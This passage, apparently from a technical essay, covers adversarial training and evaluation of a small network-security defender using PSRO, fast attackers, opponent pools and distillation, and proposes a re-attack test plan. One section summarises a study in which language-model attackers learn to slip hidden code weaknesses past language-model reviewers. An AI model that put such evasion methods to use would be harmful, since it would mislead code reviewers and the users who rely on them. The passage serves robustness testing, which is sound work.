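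The rule in step 3 determines the kind of training. If each new policy trains only against the newest saved opponent, the two sides keep countering each other. Giving all saved opponents equal shares of the games makes the method fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues warn that even a best response to an equilibrium mixture may do badly in situations that the mixture never produces, so they give every saved policy a minimum share of the games.

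PSRO stores old policies, so it can't lose them through interference. It can still miss the fourth server if step 4 never produces an attacker that goes there. It also takes a lot of computation, since fifty policies per side make 2,500 pairs, or 250,000 games at 100 games per pair. Each new policy may also have to relearn the basics of the game.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number of games needed for step 4. Ordinary PSRO runs separate games to train each side's new policy. This method runs one set of games between the current mixtures and trains all the new policies on those games. With one attacker and one defender, this halves the number of games if the shared set is the same size as each separate set would be, and the saving grows with more agents.

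However, the record contains only what the current policies do. If none of them attacks the fourth server, the new attacker can't learn from the record whether attacking it would increase its reward. Bighashdel and colleagues test three remedies. The first falls back on the current mixture where the record has little data, the second adds exploratory moves while collecting the games, and the third returns to separate games every few rounds. In Leduc poker, targeted exploration gave the best balance between accuracy and the number of games played. Periodically returning to separate games was nearly as accurate as ordinary PSRO and used far fewer games.

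These savings apply only to training. PSRO still produces a mixture of policies, so the deployed device has to store several policies or a single network that imitates them.

### Letting the attacker learn faster

In matching pennies, an attacker and a defender that learned at the same speed circled the equilibrium. Now let the attacker find its complete best response before every step the defender takes. If the defender's bias y towards heads is positive, the attacker always plays heads, and if y is negative, it always plays tails. The defender's update becomes

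$$y_{t+1}=y_t-h\,\operatorname{sign}(y_t)$$

so the bias shrinks by h at every step. With h = 0.01 and a starting bias of 0.5, the defender is within 0.01 of a fair coin after 50 steps and stays there. The attacker keeps jumping between always heads and always tails, but nobody plans to deploy the attacker.

Timescale separation means that the attacker learns much faster than the defender. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, study two versions of it. In one, the attacker learns a full best response before each defender update. In the other, both sides take one gradient step at a time, but the attacker's steps are much larger. They prove that, in both versions, the defender's exploitability, averaged over training, comes within any chosen margin δ of the lowest possible value. The number of steps needed grows only polynomially with 1/δ and the numbers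 of states and actions, provided that the game isn't too hard to explore.

The proof for the second version uses step sizes proportional to δ⁸ for the defender and δ⁴ for the attacker. With δ = 0.1 and constants ignored, the attacker's step size is 10,000 times the defender's. Large experiments are unlikely to use such an extreme ratio.

One advantage of the guarantee for small devices is that it covers individual versions of the defender. A designer can install a single version drawn at random from all of training, and on average it will be nearly as hard to exploit as possible. Fictitious play offers no such guarantee for single versions.

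But the theorem covers only policies stored as tables, with a separate probability for every action in every state. If each of the company defender's 24 readings were either high or low, such a table would have about 67 million entries. The defender instead uses a 6,020-parameter network, in which changing one weight alters the response to many situations at once, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

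Liu and colleagues also ran experiments beyond the tabular setting. In Kuhn poker, a small card game, they could calculate each defender's exploitability. Defenders trained against a full best response learned fastest and ended up the least exploitable, and training with a large enough difference in step size came close to those results. In the run they plot from Robosumo, where simulated robots wrestle, training oscillated much more at equal speeds than at two speeds. They then used PPO to train attackers against the finished defenders. The defenders trained with two speeds were harder to beat than those from equal-speed training, self-play and fictitious play.

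Using a fast attacker adds computation during training, but the small network needs no extra computation once deployed. The attacker's network can be as large as the designer's hardware allows. Training the attacker to a full best response before every defender update is seldom practical, though. If each response took eight hours, the time Gleave and colleagues needed to train an attacker, 1,000 defender updates would take eleven months.

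A fast attacker also may not search thoroughly. If it always continues from its old weights, it could get stuck, like the victims' original opponents in Gleave and colleagues' work, so restarting it occasionally probably makes sense.

### Does the opponent have to keep learning?

A designer could avoid co-adaptation by training the defender against a frozen attacker, but the defender would then fit that attacker. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared the options for code security. The attacker writes a useful program change that hides a known kind of weakness, and the defender reviews it. The attacker earns a reward only if the program still works, a test confirms that the weakness is real, and the defender misses it.

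Their main method keeps four attackers and four defenders. All of them share one frozen language model with 7 billion parameters, and each has its own small set of trainable weights, about 0.1% of the total. (That is still some 7 million, or more than 1,000 times the company's defender.) Every 50 rounds, the method removes the weakest policy and replaces it with an altered copy of a strong one or a blend of two. The scores below are on four applications that the defenders had never seen, where guessing gives 50%:

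| Defender's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 59.3% |
| Frozen attacker | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one defender, both learning | 61.4% |
| Four attackers and four defenders, all learning | 64.8% |

In Pahwa and colleagues' results, the gain over supervised training shrank from 5.5 points to 1.5 against a frozen opponent, although they write that it "vanishes". More important for co-adaptation, a single learning pair did barely better than a defender with a frozen attacker. They report that a single pair tends to settle on one strategy, after which both sides stop learning. Removing the features that keep the population varied lowered performance by 1.2 points.

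Even the best defender scored 87.0% on the application it had trained on, 22 points more than on the unseen ones. Adding six more applications and new kinds of weakness to training raised the score on unseen applications to 67.6%, so varying the task helps, in addition to varying the opponents. These tests used new applications but no new attackers trained against the frozen defender.

For small networks, the best evidence that a learning adversary can help comes from experiments on single robots. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman trained policies for two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each policy had two layers of 256 units, or about 70,000 parameters. Three adversaries took turns disturbing the robot's movements during training. In one condition, they could also see the robot's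 intended action and the activity of its policy's last hidden layer.

Afterwards, the robots ran without an adversary in 64 combinations of changed friction and body mass:

| Training | HalfCheetah, average reward | Hopper, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 902 | 673 |
| Ordinary adversaries | 914 | 645 |
| Adversaries that see the robot's internal state | 1,019 | 716 |

The third method performed best on both robots, but the differences were modest, and only its lead over ordinary adversaries on Hopper was statistically significant at the 5% level. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of the study, repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with a different learning algorithm and more runs, and found no clear benefit from letting the adversaries see the internal state. Training with either kind of adversary still produced more robust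 robots than training with none (p = 0.036 for adversaries that saw the internal state).

So a policy with 70,000 parameters is large enough to benefit from training against an adversary that also learns. But the benefit was in coping with unfamiliar physics, and these experiments didn't test the trained robots against a new adversary.

### One small network against a varied pool

Training against a varied pool of opponents keeps a policy from fitting just one, but a single network must then learn to counter them all. For example, the defender that McFadden and colleagues trained on two scripted attackers did worse against each attacker than a defender trained on that attacker alone.

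The detectors of Tian and Rizoiu didn't have to make that trade. The scores below combine missed accounts and false alarms; 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5:

| Detector trained against | Tested on copies of real accounts that adapted | Tested on accounts pre-trained for engagement | Tested on accounts pre-trained to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of real accounts | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
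| Accounts pre-trained for engagement | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Accounts pre-trained to evade | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| All groups, from hard to easy | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| All groups, from easy to hard | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The first three detectors are specialists, each fitted to its opponent. The detector trained from easy to hard matched or beat each specialist at its own task, but training on the same accounts from hard to easy produced a detector that did worse than all three. The order of training therefore determined whether training on varied accounts helped or hurt. A network with a few thousand parameters might not do as well in either order, but Tian and Rizoiu didn't test different network sizes.

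If one small network can't play well against every opponent in the pool, the designer can keep several policies and draw one at random for each game, as in the four-door game. Each policy then has fewer opponents to handle, and training one can't overwrite what another has learned. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of four would let 50 kilobytes hold eight copies of the company's defender instead of two, if the rounding doesn't make them play worse. The draw has to stay secret, so this method protects less in a long game, where the attacker can probe the defender to find out which policy is running.

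Distillation trains one small network to imitate several others. Eschmann and colleagues used it to fit the skills of 1,000 teachers into a network with 2,084 parameters, although their drones had no opponent. With an opponent, a small network might fail to reproduce a mixture of teachers. Bighashdel and colleagues cite Harold Kuhn's theorem that a single policy can reproduce any mixture of whole policies by randomising at each move, provided that the player remembers everything it has seen and done. A small network without memory doesn't meet that condition, so it might start a game like one teacher and continue like another, as the forgetful penalty shooter did. Giving it a random number that stays the same for the whole game as an extra input would let it stick to one teacher.

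A distilled network needs its own re-attack test, because it may have added weaknesses to those it copied. (There is also a middle way. Bighashdel and colleagues describe an earlier method, NeuPL, that stores all of a player's strategies in one network with shared parameters. This saves space but brings back the risk that one strategy interferes with another.)

Narrowing the task may be the least resource-intensive option. If four gateways each monitor one server, each gateway faces fewer combinations of readings than a single defender monitoring all four, though the gateways can't coordinate as easily. Ordinary code can also handle part of the task. If the program caps the count of failed logins at four before passing it to the network, an attacker gains little by flooding the logs, and the cap adds no parameters.

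### A test plan for the 6,020-parameter defender

Suppose the designer has chosen a training method for the company's defender and wants to know whether the defender's 64-unit layers make it easier to exploit. The designer would train the same defender with layers of 64, 256 and 512 units, which gives networks with 6,020, 73,220 and 277,508 parameters. Using five random seeds per width makes 15 runs.

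Everything else stays the same: the 24 readings, the number of games, the rule for choosing opponents and the size of the attacker's network. Keeping the attacker's network the same size avoids the problem in the poker experiments, where both players' networks grew together. The best learning rate may depend on the width, so each width gets the same number of trial runs to find it.

Each run saves 20 copies of its attacker at equal intervals. All 15 finished defenders then take three tests:

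| Test | Opponents for each defender | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral opponents | The 20 attackers saved in its own run, 1,000 games each | 300,000 games |
| Cross-play | Five saved attackers from each of the other 14 runs, 200 games each | 210,000 games |
| Re-attack | Three new attackers, trained for 20 million moves each | 45 attackers, 900 million moves |

A defender that loses to its own early attackers has probably forgotten how to beat them or is cycling through the same strategies. If it beats those attackers but loses to attackers from other runs, it has overfitted to its own run. The defender should play a second set of 1,000 games against the cross-play opponent it does worst against, because the worst of 70 noisy results tends to look worse than it is.

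The re-attack uses three attackers, each trained from random weights. The first has the same network size and learning method as in the original training, the second has a much larger network, and the third can see the defender's internal state, which a designer can always provide. In a simulated football game, Casper and colleagues found that attackers with this access did as well after 5 million steps as ordinary attackers after 50 million. The defender's score is its loss to whichever of the three attackers does best against it. If each attacker takes eight hours to train on four processor cores, as it did for Gleave and colleagues, a 64-core computer can train all 45 in a day.

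The designer should publish the training budget with the result and plot the loss after 1, 5, 10 and 20 million moves. If the loss is still rising at the end, the attackers needed more training. The designer should also test the new attackers against a defender with a known flaw, such as one that never protects the fourth server. If they can't beat that defender, their failure against the others is only weak evidence that the others are robust.

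Five seeds per width may be too few to compare network widths. If attackers' success rates vary between runs of the same width with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference between two widths is about 9 points with five seeds and about 4 with 20. A drop in attackers' success from 40% to 35% could easily be due to chance with five seeds, but would probably be real with 20.

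Training five more 64-unit defenders against attackers that never learn would help find the cause of any weakness. If these defenders are just as exploitable as those trained against learning attackers, mutual learning is probably not the cause.

The designer will want to repair any weaknesses the re-attack reveals by adding the successful attackers to the training pool. The defender will then have trained against those attackers, so it must be re-attacked after the repair by attackers trained from new random weights.
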